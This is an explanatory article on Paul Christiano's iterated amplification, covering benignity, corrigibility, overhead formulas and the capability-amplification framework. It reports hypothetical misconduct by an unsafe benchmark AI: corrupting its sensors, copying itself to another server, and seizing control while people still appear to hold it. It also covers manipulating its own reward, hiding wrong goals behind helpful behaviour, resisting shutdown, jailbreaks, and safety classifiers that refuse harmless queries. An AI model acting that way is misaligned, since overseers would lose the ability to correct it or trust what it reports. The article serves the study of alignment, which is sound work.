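# Security amplification and capability amplification: keeping an AI benign while matching a directly trained one

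## Iterated amplification and its two requirements

Iterated amplification is a proposed way to train AI systems that become more capable than people and still do what people want. The AI researcher Paul Christiano developed it in a series of blog posts, mostly from 2016 to 2018. A person first works on a problem with help from many copies of a weak AI. Together they do better work than either could alone, and a new AI learns from that work. Copies of the new AI then replace the old ones as the person's helpers, and the cycle repeats.

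The scheme must meet two requirements. Every AI in the sequence must be benign, meaning roughly that it never pursues goals that conflict with those of the people it serves. The last AI must also perform about as well as a benchmark system, which developers train directly by the best method they have, without regard to safety. Either requirement is trivial to meet alone, because a program that does nothing is benign and the benchmark system already performs at the required level.

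### The trade-off behind the scheme

Ajeya Cotra's *Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (2018) presents the scheme as an answer to a trade-off between alignment and capability. (In Christiano's usage, an AI is aligned with someone if it is trying to do what that person wants.) Suppose a developer wants an AI that is a good personal assistant. One option is broad reinforcement learning, in which the AI acts, people occasionally report how satisfied they are with the results, and training strengthens behavior that leads to high scores. Such an AI can find strategies that no person would have thought of. But nobody can write down everything that people care about, so the score is only a proxy, and the outcome with the highest score might be a disaster by people's real standards. Cotra thinks this could happen even if the proxy is almost right.

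The cautious option keeps the AI close to what people already do. In imitation learning, the AI copies an expert's behavior. In narrow reinforcement learning, people score each action by how reasonable it looks, without waiting for its results. Both methods lower the risk but don't remove it, and they limit the AI to roughly human ability.

The line between narrow and broad is less sharp than the labels suggest. In the discussion below Cotra's post, one reader wondered whether an AI rewarded for reasonable actions would engineer situations in which some action looks especially reasonable, for example by creating a threat so that it could be seen removing it. A reply proposed rewarding each step by V(s₁) − V(s₀), where V is a person's intuitive sense of how good a situation is, s₀ is the situation before the step and s₁ the situation after it. The AI would then lose as much reward by creating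 the threat as it gained by removing it. Another reader pointed out that these differences, added up over many steps, equal the value of the last situation minus the value of the first, so an AI that maximizes the sum is again pursuing outcomes that look good, which was the thing to avoid. The defense was that this is acceptable over short periods, which implies that the safety comes mostly from the short horizon and little from the reward formula.

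### One round of training

Cotra asks how to get an AI that is much more capable than the best humans if only narrow methods are safe. Her example is a personal assistant trained by an overseer, H.

H first trains an agent A to do the job as H would, including understanding instructions, writing emails, and scheduling meetings. This step is distillation, which trains a fast agent to reproduce a slower one's work or to earn reward according to the slower one's judgment. A has no abilities that H lacks, but it runs much faster, and H can use many copies of it at once.

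In the next step, amplification, H works with several copies of A. To organize a client's coming week, for example, H asks one copy to find the best time for the client's recurring team meeting, another to work out what to order for lunch, and another to balance the client's budget, then puts the answers together. This combined system, usually written H^A, is slow and expensive. In Christiano's illustration, H has an hour to think and can call A thousands of times. All that matters is that the system's final decisions are better than A's own.

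In the last step, H^A becomes the teacher, and a new agent A⁺ learns to produce quickly what H^A took an hour to produce. H then works with copies of A⁺, and that team trains the next agent. Each round uses the same human with better helpers.

The hope for safety is that each copy of A keeps acting as a human assistant would, so that a team of copies led by a human has no bad aims, and that narrow training gives A⁺ no new aims. The hope for performance comes from ordinary organizations, where a chief executive with a large staff gets far more done than one working alone. Cotra makes the example easier than it should be by assuming the first agent is already close to human level. A reader called this misleading, citing an exchange in which Christiano had said he would probably correct it. In Christiano's own account, the first agent is weaker than H but faster.

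Cotra compares the procedure to AlphaGo Zero, the program that taught itself the board game Go. AlphaGo Zero has a neural network that suggests moves and a slow search, guided by the network, that looks ahead through possible continuations. The search finds better moves than the network would choose alone. Training then teaches the network to predict the moves the search chooses, and the improved network guides the next search. This repeats until further search no longer changes the network's choices. The search corresponds to amplification and the training to distillation. AlphaGo Zero's search is a fixed algorithm, whereas in Christiano's scheme a human decides each time how to use the helpers.

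Go also makes the two requirements hard to tell apart, because people judge a Go program only by whether it wins. But a program can meet one without the other. It might play to win but play badly, or it might be very good at reaching positions that it wrongly rates as valuable, and so pursue the wrong goal capably.

Christiano described the idealized limit of amplification in January 2016. He imagined a man named Hugh with a machine that answers each question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine too. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of Hugh, who can consult another copy, and so on without end. Christiano named this HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH." William Saunders's *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (2018) treats HCH as a bound on what the scheme could achieve with a human overseer.

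A calculation by one of Cotra's readers illustrates how the limit builds up. Suppose the starting agent is useless, H always has two helpers, and every new agent imitates its teacher perfectly. If one agent does the work of k people, the next does the work of 2k + 1, because it imitates H and two helpers. After n rounds, the agent imitates a group of 2ⁿ − 1 people, which is 1,023 after ten rounds. Real training would lose something at each step, and the calculation doesn't show whether a thousand people, each seeing only part of the problem, can solve it.

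### Benign and corrigible

Christiano introduced the term "benign" in 2016 for an agent that does not optimize for anything that conflicts with the preferences of the people it serves. A "malign" agent, by contrast, actively optimizes for something bad. Because the definition of "benign" concerns only what an agent optimizes for, even an inert object can be benign. Christiano gave the example of a window, which is benign but will not protect anyone from a sight that drives them mad.

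In *Corrigibility* (2017), Christiano wrote that he should have been arguing for a different property. He calls an AI corrigible if it helps its users find out whether they built the right AI, correct their mistakes, and make better decisions, while keeping them informed of its behavior and in effective control of their resources. It should also help ensure that their AI systems keep doing so. Other writers had often used the word more narrowly, for behavior such as respecting an off switch.

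Christiano changed his mind because the scheme needs a property that survives many rounds of training. If an agent has a slightly wrong idea of what its overseer wants, and then helps to produce its successor, the error may persist or grow. But the agent can still know that the overseer would like that idea improved. A corrigible agent would act on this knowledge, so small errors would tend to shrink. He compares such a system to someone walking along the bottom of a ravine rather than on a balance beam. He described the argument as "not at all formal" and gave about even odds that there is a clean concept of corrigibility that people can state in advance and that matters for analyzing AI systems.

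Christiano thinks that corrigibility implies alignment, but not the reverse. Suppose someone gives an AI an indirect definition of their long-term values, and the AI pursues those values effectively. It might well take power away from that person temporarily, to expand faster or to keep them safer. Christiano would call this AI aligned but not corrigible.

None of these words means competent or free of mistakes. In 2018 Christiano described an assistant that buys apples because it believes its user likes them, when the user prefers oranges. The assistant is trying to do what the user wants, so it counts as aligned. An aligned AI might also make graver errors, such as overlooking a harmful side effect or building a dangerous AI while trying to build a safe one. Christiano accepted that a benign AI could in principle blow up the world through incompetence.

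Wei Dai, a persistent critic of the scheme, objected that a definition based on motives treats some problems he considers urgent as matters of competence, such as helping people understand their own values and defending those values against manipulation by other AIs. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, answered that a well-motivated AI would easily see that it should help with these problems and avoid irreversible, high-impact actions in the meantime. Wei Dai replied that seeing this is easy but helping is much harder, and that an AI cannot tell which actions are high-impact without knowing a good deal about what people value. Christiano conceded that a definition should not settle priorities, but kept the distinction because he wanted to study the problems separately. This is a defensible way to divide the work, though complete success by his definition would leave Wei Dai's problems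 open.

### The two claims and their limits

In March 2017 Christiano stated the two requirements as claims about a version of the scheme built on model-free reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns how to act from rewards, without planning ahead using an explicit model of the world. He claimed that all of the agents are benign and that the final agent has state-of-the-art performance. He argued for benignity by induction over the training and amplification steps. For performance, he argued that wherever the sequence of agents might stop improving, amplification can always improve it further, up to the limit of what the learning algorithm can learn. He had not formalized either claim and was not sure anyone could do so completely. He put the chance that the basic strategy would eventually work for agents of this type at "perhaps as high as 50%."

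Cotra lists conditions that seem necessary for success, though probably not sufficient. For the agent to stay benign, both distillation and amplification must preserve alignment. For it to perform as well as a directly trained agent, at least some human experts must be able to keep improving through amplification without limit. This presupposes a threshold of general ability above which a person can eventually solve any problem that an arbitrarily intelligent system could solve, given enough time, memory and equally able assistants, which is a strong assumption about people as well as machines. Cotra expects the finished agent to need about as much compute to run as a conventional one, because it is also a learned model. She leaves open whether training it would take a practical amount of compute.

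Even if both claims are true, they promise less than a reader might suppose. On Saunders's summary, the scheme produces an agent only as capable as some known unaligned learning algorithm. His list of things that Christiano does not claim for the finished agent is worth having in full:

- It may be unable to solve directly every problem that a human can solve.
- It may take an unsafe action that ends in catastrophe.
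- It may act on a misunderstanding of its users' commands or values.
- It may be unable to improve itself, or design a successor, safely.
- It may be no more capable than an unaligned competitor.

Christiano's version is also limited to the parts of an AI that learn by model-free methods. A system that also plans extensively with a model of the world would need a separate safe version of its planning component, which he thought was a likely obstacle.

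### Names and dates

Three similar terms are often confused. Capability amplification means using a policy (a rule for choosing actions) to implement a better one, however much time and computation that takes. Reliability amplification lowers the chance that an agent fails at random. Security amplification makes it harder to find an input that makes an agent behave badly.

Security amplification is one of several ways to keep agents benign. It addresses weaknesses that an agent inherits from the human who trained it, such as susceptibility to trickery or threats. Random failures and weaknesses that arise in the learning process itself need other remedies. Pairing security amplification with the benignity requirement and capability amplification with the performance requirement is therefore wrong, or at least too simple.

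The boundary with capability amplification is also loose. An agent that is harder to fool is in a sense more capable, and Christiano says that capability amplification, read broadly, includes security amplification. He expected meta-execution, in which many copies of an agent each handle a small piece of a problem, to provide both. He thought reliability amplification would probably need something completely different. He still separated security amplification from capability amplification, because either might turn out to be possible without the other and because two weaker claims are easier to examine than one strong claim.

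The name of the whole scheme has also changed. Christiano earlier used "bootstrapping" and "policy amplification" for what he later called capability amplification. ALBA was one implementation. Cotra called the scheme "iterated distillation and amplification," often shortened to IDA. Eliezer Yudkowsky cited both ALBA and Cotra's summary as descriptions of the approach when he criticized it in an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

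| Date | Publication |
|---|---|
| January 2016 | Christiano describes HCH |
| October 2016 | Christiano defines capability amplification (2 October) and security amplification (26 October) |
| March 2017 | Christiano states the two claims |
| June 2017 | Christiano argues for corrigibility in place of benignity |
| 2018 | Cotra and Saunders publish their summaries |
| October 2018 | Christiano begins to republish the main posts as a sequence |

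Most readers now find the older posts in Christiano's (2018) sequence *Iterated Amplification*, where the printed dates can be two years or more later than the ideas.

Surveys of AI alignment still cover iterated distillation and amplification, usually under scalable oversight, meaning methods for supervising AI on tasks that people cannot easily judge. The term "security amplification" has largely dropped out of use. A reader of Christiano's post about it later searched the forum LessWrong for that term and "meta-execution" and found one passing reference in three years.

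In forum posts from 2026, people argue against corrigibility as a goal and debate its place in Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models. Much of the technical work uses a narrower meaning of corrigibility than Christiano's, which also includes helping users notice that a correction is needed. *Corrigibility Transformation*, a 2026 paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, presents a way to construct goals that give an AI no reason to resist correction or shutdown. The method rewards each action by how well it would have served the original goal if the AI had rejected any update, so the AI gains nothing by actually rejecting one. This produced corrigible behavior in simple grid worlds and in language models that received the goal through a prompt.

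## The benchmark system and the cost of matching it

Requiring the last agent to match a benchmark means little until someone specifies the benchmark and how many extra resources are acceptable. In March 2018 Christiano described a possibly unsafe algorithm in detail so that he could work out how it would cause trouble and look for a safer variant that performs nearly as well. He did not propose that anyone build the original.

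### The parts of the benchmark

The system has three parts, which its developers train at the same time. One is a generative model, a network that predicts what the system will observe next, given everything it has done and observed. Training raises the probability that the network assigns to the observations that followed. The network can then generate likely results of actions that nobody has tried.

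Another part is a reward function. People look at sequences of actions, together with the observations that the generative model predicts for them, and score each sequence. A second network learns to predict the scores. The sequences people score are those the system currently ranks as most promising, not a random sample.

The remaining part consists of a policy, which proposes actions, and a value function, which estimates how well things will go from a given point. Both learn to predict the results of a tree search, roughly as in AlphaZero. The search uses the generative model to predict the consequences of actions and the reward function to score them, whereas in Go the rules determine both the consequences of a move and the winner. When in use, the system also runs the search before each decision.

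Christiano thought it plausible that with very powerful networks the benchmark system could decisively outcompete humans, because it could search through long sequences of actions for the ones people would rate highly. It is harder to match than the model-free agents that his 2017 claims were about, because it plans with a learned model of the world.

### How the benchmark fails

Suppose the system runs a factory, and people judge it by camera pictures and reports. As its plans grow more complicated, people can no longer follow the reason for each action, so they have to judge the plans by whether the predicted results look good. It will often be easier to improve the pictures than the factory, because there are far fewer constraints on what a camera shows than on what a factory is like. People would give crude tampering a low score if they recognized it, but some tampering is very hard to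 recognize. In Christiano's examples, the AI cooperates with an outside attacker who corrupts a sensor, or it copies itself to another server and arranges the corruption from there. The search makes this worse because it selects whatever gets a high score, including tampering that people will miss.

Christiano considered two other scoring rules that might help and judged both unworkable. Under the first, people score whether they remain in control. But they can at best tell whether they seem to be in control, and if that differs at all from actually being in control, the AI can take control while they still seem to have it. They might discover this later, when they try to use their control and do not get what they want. That test depends on judging outcomes, which leads to the second rule, under which people score how good the outcomes are. They would then have to evaluate a whole world in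 the far future, after many decisions about what kind of world they wanted.

The argument depends on the system planning far ahead. In Christiano's design, rewards in the distant future count for nearly as much as immediate ones. A system that optimized only for reward in the next hour would have less incentive to corrupt its sensors, but it would also be less useful, and a competitor could always build one that plans further ahead.

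The policy and value function might also learn the wrong goals, even if the scores were perfect. Early in training they contain a mixture of rules of thumb that correlate with high scores. Later, a strong network may start to reason backward from whatever those rules treat as valuable. Developers want this, because it is how the policy guides the search. But a great many networks with wrong goals would score equally well on the training data, and a rough mixture of goals is probably easier to learn than exactly what people want. Further training can improve the network's behavior by correcting its goals, or by making it better at seeing that appearing helpful serves the goals it already has. Christiano expected some of both, which would produce a system with somewhat wrong goals and a practical reason to look helpful. If many such systems stopped looking helpful at the same time, people would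 be in something like a conflict with the machines they had built. He presented this as a theoretical picture that he thought past experience with deep learning tended to support.

A last problem is that the learned reward function may give a very high score to a terrible outcome that no person ever rated, because neural networks often behave strangely on inputs unlike their training data. The AI needs considerable control over its own observations to reach the strangest inputs, so the errors it can reach are mostly ones where it has already gained that control. People can rate these cases and retrain the reward function. Christiano worried that each repair would make observations harder to manipulate, until only systems that could physically overpower people could still manipulate them.

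### What the safe version changes

Christiano thought his research had a chance of producing a system that is nearly as good as the benchmark and does nothing terrible. An overseer working with many copies of the AI replaces the unaided scorer and can ask what an action does and why. The policy can also learn from the overseer's considered decisions, as it learns from tree search in the benchmark. The generative model is harder to replace because its predicted observations leave out most of what an overseer would need to know about a plan. Obtaining the missing information is the problem of informed oversight. For the learned networks, Christiano relied on techniques such as adversarial training, in which developers search for inputs that make a network misbehave and then train on them. All of this requires a definition of bad behavior, and his leading candidate was behavior that is not corrigible.

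For such a system to keep up with the benchmark, amplification has to reach decisions at least as good as those of a tree search guided by human scores, and the reliability techniques have to remove bad behavior without removing useful ability. Both have to do this without adding much overhead, a condition Christiano quantified.

### Calculating the overhead

Christiano's *Directions and desiderata for AI alignment* (2017) sets a strict standard for calling an alignment method competitive. The fraction of resources that goes to alignment must shrink toward zero as AI systems become more powerful, a condition he called sublinear overhead. For example, if alignment took extra resources equal to the square root of what a system otherwise needs, a system that needs 100 units would take 10 more, or 10%, while one that needs 10,000 would take 100 more, or 1%. The method must also work without special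 engineering for each application and without ruling out any technique that developers might want to use.

A month later Christiano broke the overhead of his own scheme into parts:

overhead = s + r × c

Here s is the slowdown from learning a reward function and making the agent robust, since both may require running the agent more often during training. The overseer is called r times for each call to the agent, and each overseer call takes as many resources as c agent calls. Christiano said he would be happy with s = 10%, r = 0.01% and c = 1,000. The overseer then adds 0.01% × 1,000 = 10%, for a total of 20%. By his stricter standard, even that total would have to fall as systems improved.

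The sum is very sensitive to r and c, as a few variations on his example show.

| Slowdown (s) | Overseer calls (r) | Cost of a call (c) | Overhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 | 20% |
| 10% | 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 11% |
| 10% | 1 in 100 | 1,000 | 1,010% |
| 10% | 1 in 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 10,010% |
| 10% | 1 in 10 million | 1,000,000 | 20% |

Christiano illustrated r with a rate of one call in a hundred, at which training takes about eleven times as many resources as the benchmark. He also wondered whether the amplified system might take a million times as many resources to run as the agent. In that case, the agent would have to learn from one overseer judgment for every ten million of its actions. So the scheme needs both a good overseer and very efficient use of feedback.

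The amount of human time needed also depends on how often training calls the overseer. Suppose training runs the agent a billion times, and each overseer call takes a person an hour. If one run in 10,000 calls the overseer, people work 100,000 hours, or about 50 years of full-time work, which a large company could afford. If one run in a hundred does, they work about 5,000 years.

Christiano thought it plausible but "far from certain" that s would shrink as algorithms improved. Reward learning and adversarial training might make the agent better at its job, in which case the time spent on them would not be wasted. The extra concepts a safe agent must learn, such as deferring to human control, may also not get harder as quickly as its tasks do.

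The formula leaves out the time needed to train a whole sequence of agents, as the scheme requires. Training N agents might take N times as long as training one, which Christiano thought would make the scheme unworkable unless developers could avoid it. If each agent takes 20% as long to train as the next, the whole sequence takes 1 + 0.2 + 0.04 + … = 1.25 times as long as the last agent alone, an overhead of 25%. If every agent also carries the 20% overhead from the formula, the total is 1.25 × 1.2 = 1.5 times as long, an overhead of 50%. The overhead is larger when training times rise more slowly along the sequence. Even without the formula's 20%, a long sequence takes twice as long as the last agent alone if each agent takes half as long as the next, and ten times as long if each takes 90% as long.

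Developers could also reuse work from earlier agents, or train a single agent that helps define its own reward as it learns. Christiano thought the single-agent version more practical but riskier. An agent that helps its own overseer could manipulate the reward so that it rewards further manipulation. To prevent this, the overseer must sometimes work without the agent or consult an older copy of it, which brings back part of the sequence and some of the work it requires. With only one agent, it is also harder to make sure that capabilities rise gradually.

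### Training cost and usefulness

All of these figures measure the cost of producing an agent, not how good the agent will be. Hubinger (2020) distinguishes the two in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*. A proposal has training competitiveness if a team with a reasonable lead over its rivals could train the system without losing that lead. It has performance competitiveness if the finished system can do the jobs people want advanced AI to do.

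Hubinger applied both tests to imitative amplification, the version in which each new agent imitates a human who has the previous agent's help. He expected training to be competitive for mostly intellectual work such as general decision-making, because imitating human language can teach an agent a great deal. He did not expect this for skills such as fine motor control. Training could also be uncompetitive if the overseer has to inspect each new model for signs of deception and the models are too opaque to pass.

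Performance depends on whether people can break every hard task into easier parts. If some problems require a flash of insight that no team of helpers can reproduce, the final agent will fall short no matter how little its training costs. Hubinger added that only the people who supply the training data need this ability, and a developer can choose and train them.

This version also requires the new model to do the work of a human and many helpers much more efficiently than they do, since training would otherwise be impractical. But a model that manages this may become more capable than the systems it imitates, and so harder for them to check.

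### Why the standard is so strict

Christiano argued for low overhead because of competition. If safe systems cost more to build or run, whoever accepts the greatest risk of catastrophe will by default have the most efficient systems. Governments could require every developer to pay the extra cost, but such rules are hard to enforce within one country and harder between countries, since a country that slows its own industry may fall behind a less careful one. He accepted that society can pay something for safety, but a higher cost makes the necessary agreement harder to reach and keep.

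He also meant the strict standard to help keep researchers honest. It is fairly easy to see that a method might add almost no overhead, but if it clearly adds some, it is very hard to predict how much. People who allow themselves a moderate overhead will tend to be optimistic about its size.

*Directions and desiderata* sets two further conditions for similar reasons. A method should be secure, meaning that it rests on an argument that holds even in the worst case, not only on a record of working well so far. Christiano hoped that an AI would never respond to a bad input by actively trying to hurt people, though he did not expect it to perform well on every input. A method should also be scalable, meaning that it keeps working as the underlying learning becomes more powerful. Otherwise researchers must keep repairing it, and they may not keep up if AI progress is very fast.

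Christiano expected people to object that nobody can meet all these conditions. He answered that he had seen no fundamental obstacle so far. If there was one, he wanted to understand it in detail, because that would improve later research and help institutions prepare for unsatisfactory methods.

A commenter on *Directions and desiderata for AI alignment* doubted that research would settle the matter either way. Researchers might spend years trying to build an AI they can show to be robust, without succeeding or learning why they can't. Meanwhile, ordinary systems might turn out to be robust enough never to fail catastrophically, in which case most of the work would have been useless. The commenter thought only conceptual reasoning was likely to reveal a fundamental obstacle. They were pessimistic about such reasoning, but less confidently, because it has sometimes proved very important.

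This objection is strongest against the demand for security, because meeting that demand requires an argument about cases that nobody has tested. It is weaker against the demand for low cost, because developers can measure cost. But nobody could recognize the commenter's hopeful outcome in advance. Christiano wanted assurance before any catastrophic failure, and until one happens, a system that will never fail that way looks the same as one that has not done so yet.

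### Measured costs in 2025 and 2026

A developer who cared only about performance would not build the 2018 system today. The obvious benchmark now is a large language model trained first to predict text and then with large-scale reinforcement learning, using rewards from human ratings, other models' ratings and automatic checks such as software tests. One network serves as both generative model and policy, and the model's written reasoning replaces much of the tree search. When people or models give the ratings, training still rewards outputs that look good. Automatic checks are harder to fool, but they exist only for some tasks, and a program can pass its tests without doing what its users need.

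Researchers usually measure what safety training costs such a model as an "alignment tax" or "safety tax." *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines it as

Δ_tax = Φ(θ_pre) − Φ(θ_safe)

where Φ is the score on a set of general tests, θ_pre is the model before safety training and θ_safe is the model after it. This differs from Christiano's overhead in two ways. It measures lost performance, where he measured the extra cost of equal performance. And it compares the safe model with a pretrained one, which is a lower standard than his benchmark. A model could show no tax at all and still be far behind one that had spent the same effort on reinforcement learning purely for ability.

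The reported taxes vary. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025), Lin and colleagues found that reinforcement learning from human feedback made models worse at translation, reading comprehension and answering general questions. Huang and colleagues gave a reasoning model further training on two safety datasets, and the dataset that made it safer also reduced its general ability more. The survey describes such losses as inevitable, and reports that the best remedies still left a slight one. But *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) describes a method that adds synthetic data to the ordinary training mix with only a marginal effect on general capabilities. The paper also argues that developers are more likely to adopt a safety technique if it is simple to add and reduces ability only slightly, which is Christiano's point about competition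 applied to a single company.

Some of the clearest figures come from a safeguard outside the model. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) introduced separate networks that monitor a model's inputs and outputs and block harmful content, mainly help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They guard against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safety training, but do not make the model itself benign. The prototype withstood thousands of hours of jailbreak attempts, but it refused too many harmless requests and needed a lot of computation.

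According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the first full version of the classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. It added 23.7% to the model's computation and caused the model to refuse an extra 0.38% of harmless queries. The successor adds roughly 1% to the model's computation and refuses 0.05% of harmless queries.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) compared four designs. The table gives each design's compute as a percentage of the compute used by the older classifiers, not of the compute used by the model they protect. If the older classifiers added 23.7% to the model's compute, the 3.5% in the last row is a little under 1% of the model's own compute.

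| Design | Compute, relative to the older classifiers | Serious vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Real queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older design: separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads the whole exchange | 150% | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier first, larger one if needed | 27.8% | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe first, larger classifier if needed | 3.5% | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

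In the third design, a small classifier checks every exchange and passes about 10% of them to a larger one that uses three times as much computation. If the larger classifier would use 1 unit of computation to check everything, this cascade uses 1/3 + 10% × 1, or about 0.43. The last design replaces the small classifier with a probe, a simple calculation on values that the protected model has already computed. The probe adds close to zero computation and passes on about 5.5% of exchanges, so the total is about 0.055, roughly an eighth of the previous figure. Both totals have the same form as Christiano's overhead formula, which adds the computation for a light check on everything to that for a heavier judge used rarely.

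The other improvements are less certain. The new system refused 0.05% of queries, compared with 0.38% for the original published system. But when Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt that older design, it refused only 0.073%, and the two intermediate designs refused fewer queries than the new system. The new system's low vulnerability rate is based on a single serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts. At the older design's rate, testers would have found three or four on average, so luck could account for part of the difference.

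The probe comes close to what Christiano meant by sublinear overhead. The compute it needs grows with the number of layers in the protected model times their width, while the compute needed to run a standard model grows roughly with the number of layers times the width squared. The probe's share of the total therefore shrinks as models get wider. The larger classifier's share is not guaranteed to shrink, because a more capable model may produce exchanges that only a more capable classifier, which needs more compute, can interpret.

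## How capability amplification builds a stronger agent from a weaker one

Distillation produces a faster but usually weaker copy of its teacher, so repeating it alone would lose ability in every round. Amplification therefore has to supply all the improvement needed for the last agent to match the benchmark.

In October 2016, Christiano argued that imitation, human approval and simple written goals are all inadequate guides for systems that exceed human ability. He proposed defining a procedure that turns any policy into a better one, without first defining what makes a policy good.

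### The problem and an example

Given a policy A, which maps observations to actions, the task is to implement a better policy, A⁺, within a time limit. (Here A⁺ is the slow amplified system itself, whereas in Cotra's account it is the fast agent trained to imitate that system.) In Christiano's illustration, A runs in one second and people have a day to implement A⁺, which is 86,400 times as long. They can run many copies of A, let the copies interact, use other tools, and think about the problem themselves. A⁺ does nothing more after the day ends. People can also start with the trivial policy ∅, which never does anything, so ∅⁺ is whatever they can do in a day by themselves.

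Suppose people have twenty seconds to answer the question "Which is more water-soluble, table salt or table sugar?" Alone, A answers that it doesn't know. A person then asks A how to quantify water-solubility, and A replies that one measures how much of the substance dissolves in a fixed quantity of water. The person asks how much salt dissolves in a liter of water (360 grams) and how much sugar does (2 kilograms). Since 2,000 / 360 is about 5.6, the person concludes that sugar is about six times as soluble as salt, which is A⁺'s answer. The person contributed a plan for combining facts A already had, and the plan worked because the question splits into parts that A can answer.

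Christiano gave two reasons to think capability amplification is easier than building a good AI outright. People start with a policy only slightly weaker than the one they want, and their implementation can be extremely inefficient. A reader replied that the starting policy doesn't help unless it is already fairly good. If people could efficiently improve any policy, they could start with a neural network with random weights, improve it repeatedly, and solve the whole problem. On this view, the real advantage is that the implementation can be inefficient.

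### Reachability and obstructions

One round of amplification will not usually be enough, so Christiano defined what a series of rounds can achieve. Let 𝒜 be the set of policies that developers can run efficiently, such as all policies a ten-layer neural network can implement. A ⪰ B means that people would be at least as happy with A as with B in every situation they expect to arise in practice. Many pairs of policies are incomparable because each policy is better in some situations.

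A policy C is reachable from A if 𝒜 contains a chain of policies B₀, B₁, …, Bₙ that starts at A and ends at C, with

Bᵢ⁺ ⪰ Bᵢ₊₁

at every step. Each step corresponds to one round of amplification and distillation, with Bᵢ₊₁ no better than the amplified Bᵢ. Ideally, every policy in 𝒜 would be reachable from ∅.

An obstruction is a division of 𝒜 into two parts, 𝓛 and 𝓗, such that amplifying a policy in 𝓛 never produces a policy at least as good as any policy in 𝓗. A chain that starts in 𝓛 can then never leave it. Conversely, if some policy is unreachable from A, there is an obstruction. Let 𝓛 contain A and everything reachable from A, and let 𝓗 contain the rest of 𝒜. If amplifying a policy in 𝓛 could match one in 𝓗, that policy in 𝓗 would be reachable, which contradicts the definition of 𝓗. Researchers can therefore look both for better procedures and for proofs that no procedure of a given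 kind can go further.

Another reader criticized the definition because a chain may pass through a policy worse than the best one people could have trained at that point. A worse policy might respond better to amplification, so a chain could exist without anyone knowing how to find it.

### A function that only one person can compute

Christiano's example of an obstruction uses a random function f, which assigns 0 or 1 to every string of bits. One person's brain encodes f. Other people can learn f's value for a string only by reading the string to that person, at one bit per second, and hearing the answer. The amplification procedure lasts N seconds.

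The proof is simplest if policies differ only in how much of f they know. Let Pₖ be the policy that gives the correct value for every string of up to k bits and no answer for longer ones. Put the policies with k ≤ N into 𝓛 and those with k > N into 𝓗. A person amplifying a policy in 𝓛 can learn about f only from the policy, which knows values for strings of up to N bits, and from what they hear, which is at most N bits before time runs out. Because f is random, this information doesn't help predict its value for any string of N + 1 bits. The amplified policy can only guess for such a string and will be wrong half the time on average, while every policy in 𝓗 is right. The division is therefore an obstruction, and no number of further rounds will turn a policy in 𝓛 into one in 𝓗.

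How much this matters depends on what f encodes. If f is just noise, any other random function would work as well. If f contains details of what the person values, an agent without it can still understand that people want to avoid anything terrible, stay in control of their AI systems, and not fall behind competitors. Christiano thought this understanding would be enough until the agent could learn more. Lacking f is a bigger problem if f helps an agent act effectively, for instance by making its predictions more accurate, because a rival system that has f might outcompete one that doesn't.

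In the discussion below Yudkowsky's *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (2018), Christiano credited Wei Dai with a realistic version of the objection. A person may have learned a skill that they can use only on the kind of input they practiced on. If no one in the amplification process ever sees a whole input of that kind, the process can't use the skill and has to learn it again from scratch. Christiano replied that amplification was never supposed to supply facts about the world without contact with it. He said it should converge to a good way of learning from data, which the agent can get separately. For him, the open question was whether people who had never practiced the skill could still work it out, given enough time and copies of themselves.

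### From a hint to a shared memory

Christiano described four increasingly powerful ways for copies of an agent to work together.

In the simplest scheme, one copy of the weaker agent reads the observation and writes a hint. A second copy, the leader, reads the observation and the hint, then chooses an action. Together, the two copies have twice as long to think as one, and the hint only has to be better than no hint to be useful.

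Next, the leader can create helpers and question them. Each helper has an identification number, so the leader can ask it another question later or copy it after it has learned something useful. The hint scheme is the special case in which the leader creates one helper and asks it one question.

With recursion, helpers can create helpers of their own. Messages can also contain pointers, which identify other agents without repeating the information they hold. If a thousand agents each hold one page of a book, and another agent records who holds which page, an agent can pass on the whole book by sending only a pointer to the agent with that record.

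The most powerful version adds a large external memory. The leader learns where the observation is stored but does not have to read all of it. Any agent can run a program on the memory and see the result, or send a colleague a pointer to a stored item and ask, for example, whether it differs from random bytes. A program can also produce the final action, which may be far too long for any one agent to write. Christiano called this version universal and later formalized it as meta-execution.

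Some recent language-model systems closely resemble the last design. *Recursive Language Models* (2025) describes a system that stores the user's prompt as a variable in a Python environment. The model writes code to examine the prompt and can call itself on pieces of it, so the prompt can be longer than the model's context window. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that a recursive version of GPT-5-mini outperformed ordinary GPT-5 on difficult long-input tests, at a lower cost per query. So a weaker model can outperform a stronger one solely because of how its work is organized. But these tests favor the method, since models become less accurate as their inputs get longer, and splitting a long input helps even if no piece requires much thought.

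In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) combined this kind of organization with distillation by training a model on answers assembled from its solutions to easier subproblems.

### The limit of repeated amplification

Let H stand for everything a person does with their ordinary tools. Amplification defines A⁺ as a simple computation that calls on H and A. If we start with no agent, written ∅, the first policy, ∅⁺, calls only on H. The next policy, ∅⁺⁺, calls on H and ∅⁺, so it is also a simple computation on H, because ∅⁺ is one. The same holds after any number of rounds. These computations are easy to describe, but the compute needed to run them grows exponentially with the number of rounds.

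Under what Christiano called simple ergodicity assumptions, the sequence converges to a fixed point, Ω, which further amplification leaves unchanged. Ω is very similar to HCH. Nobody could compute Ω, but researchers can use it to look for obstructions, since the whole scheme can't achieve any task that Ω can't do. They can also test the scheme without an AI. If they can't design a way for many copies of a person to do a task together, they can't design an amplification procedure that achieves that task either.

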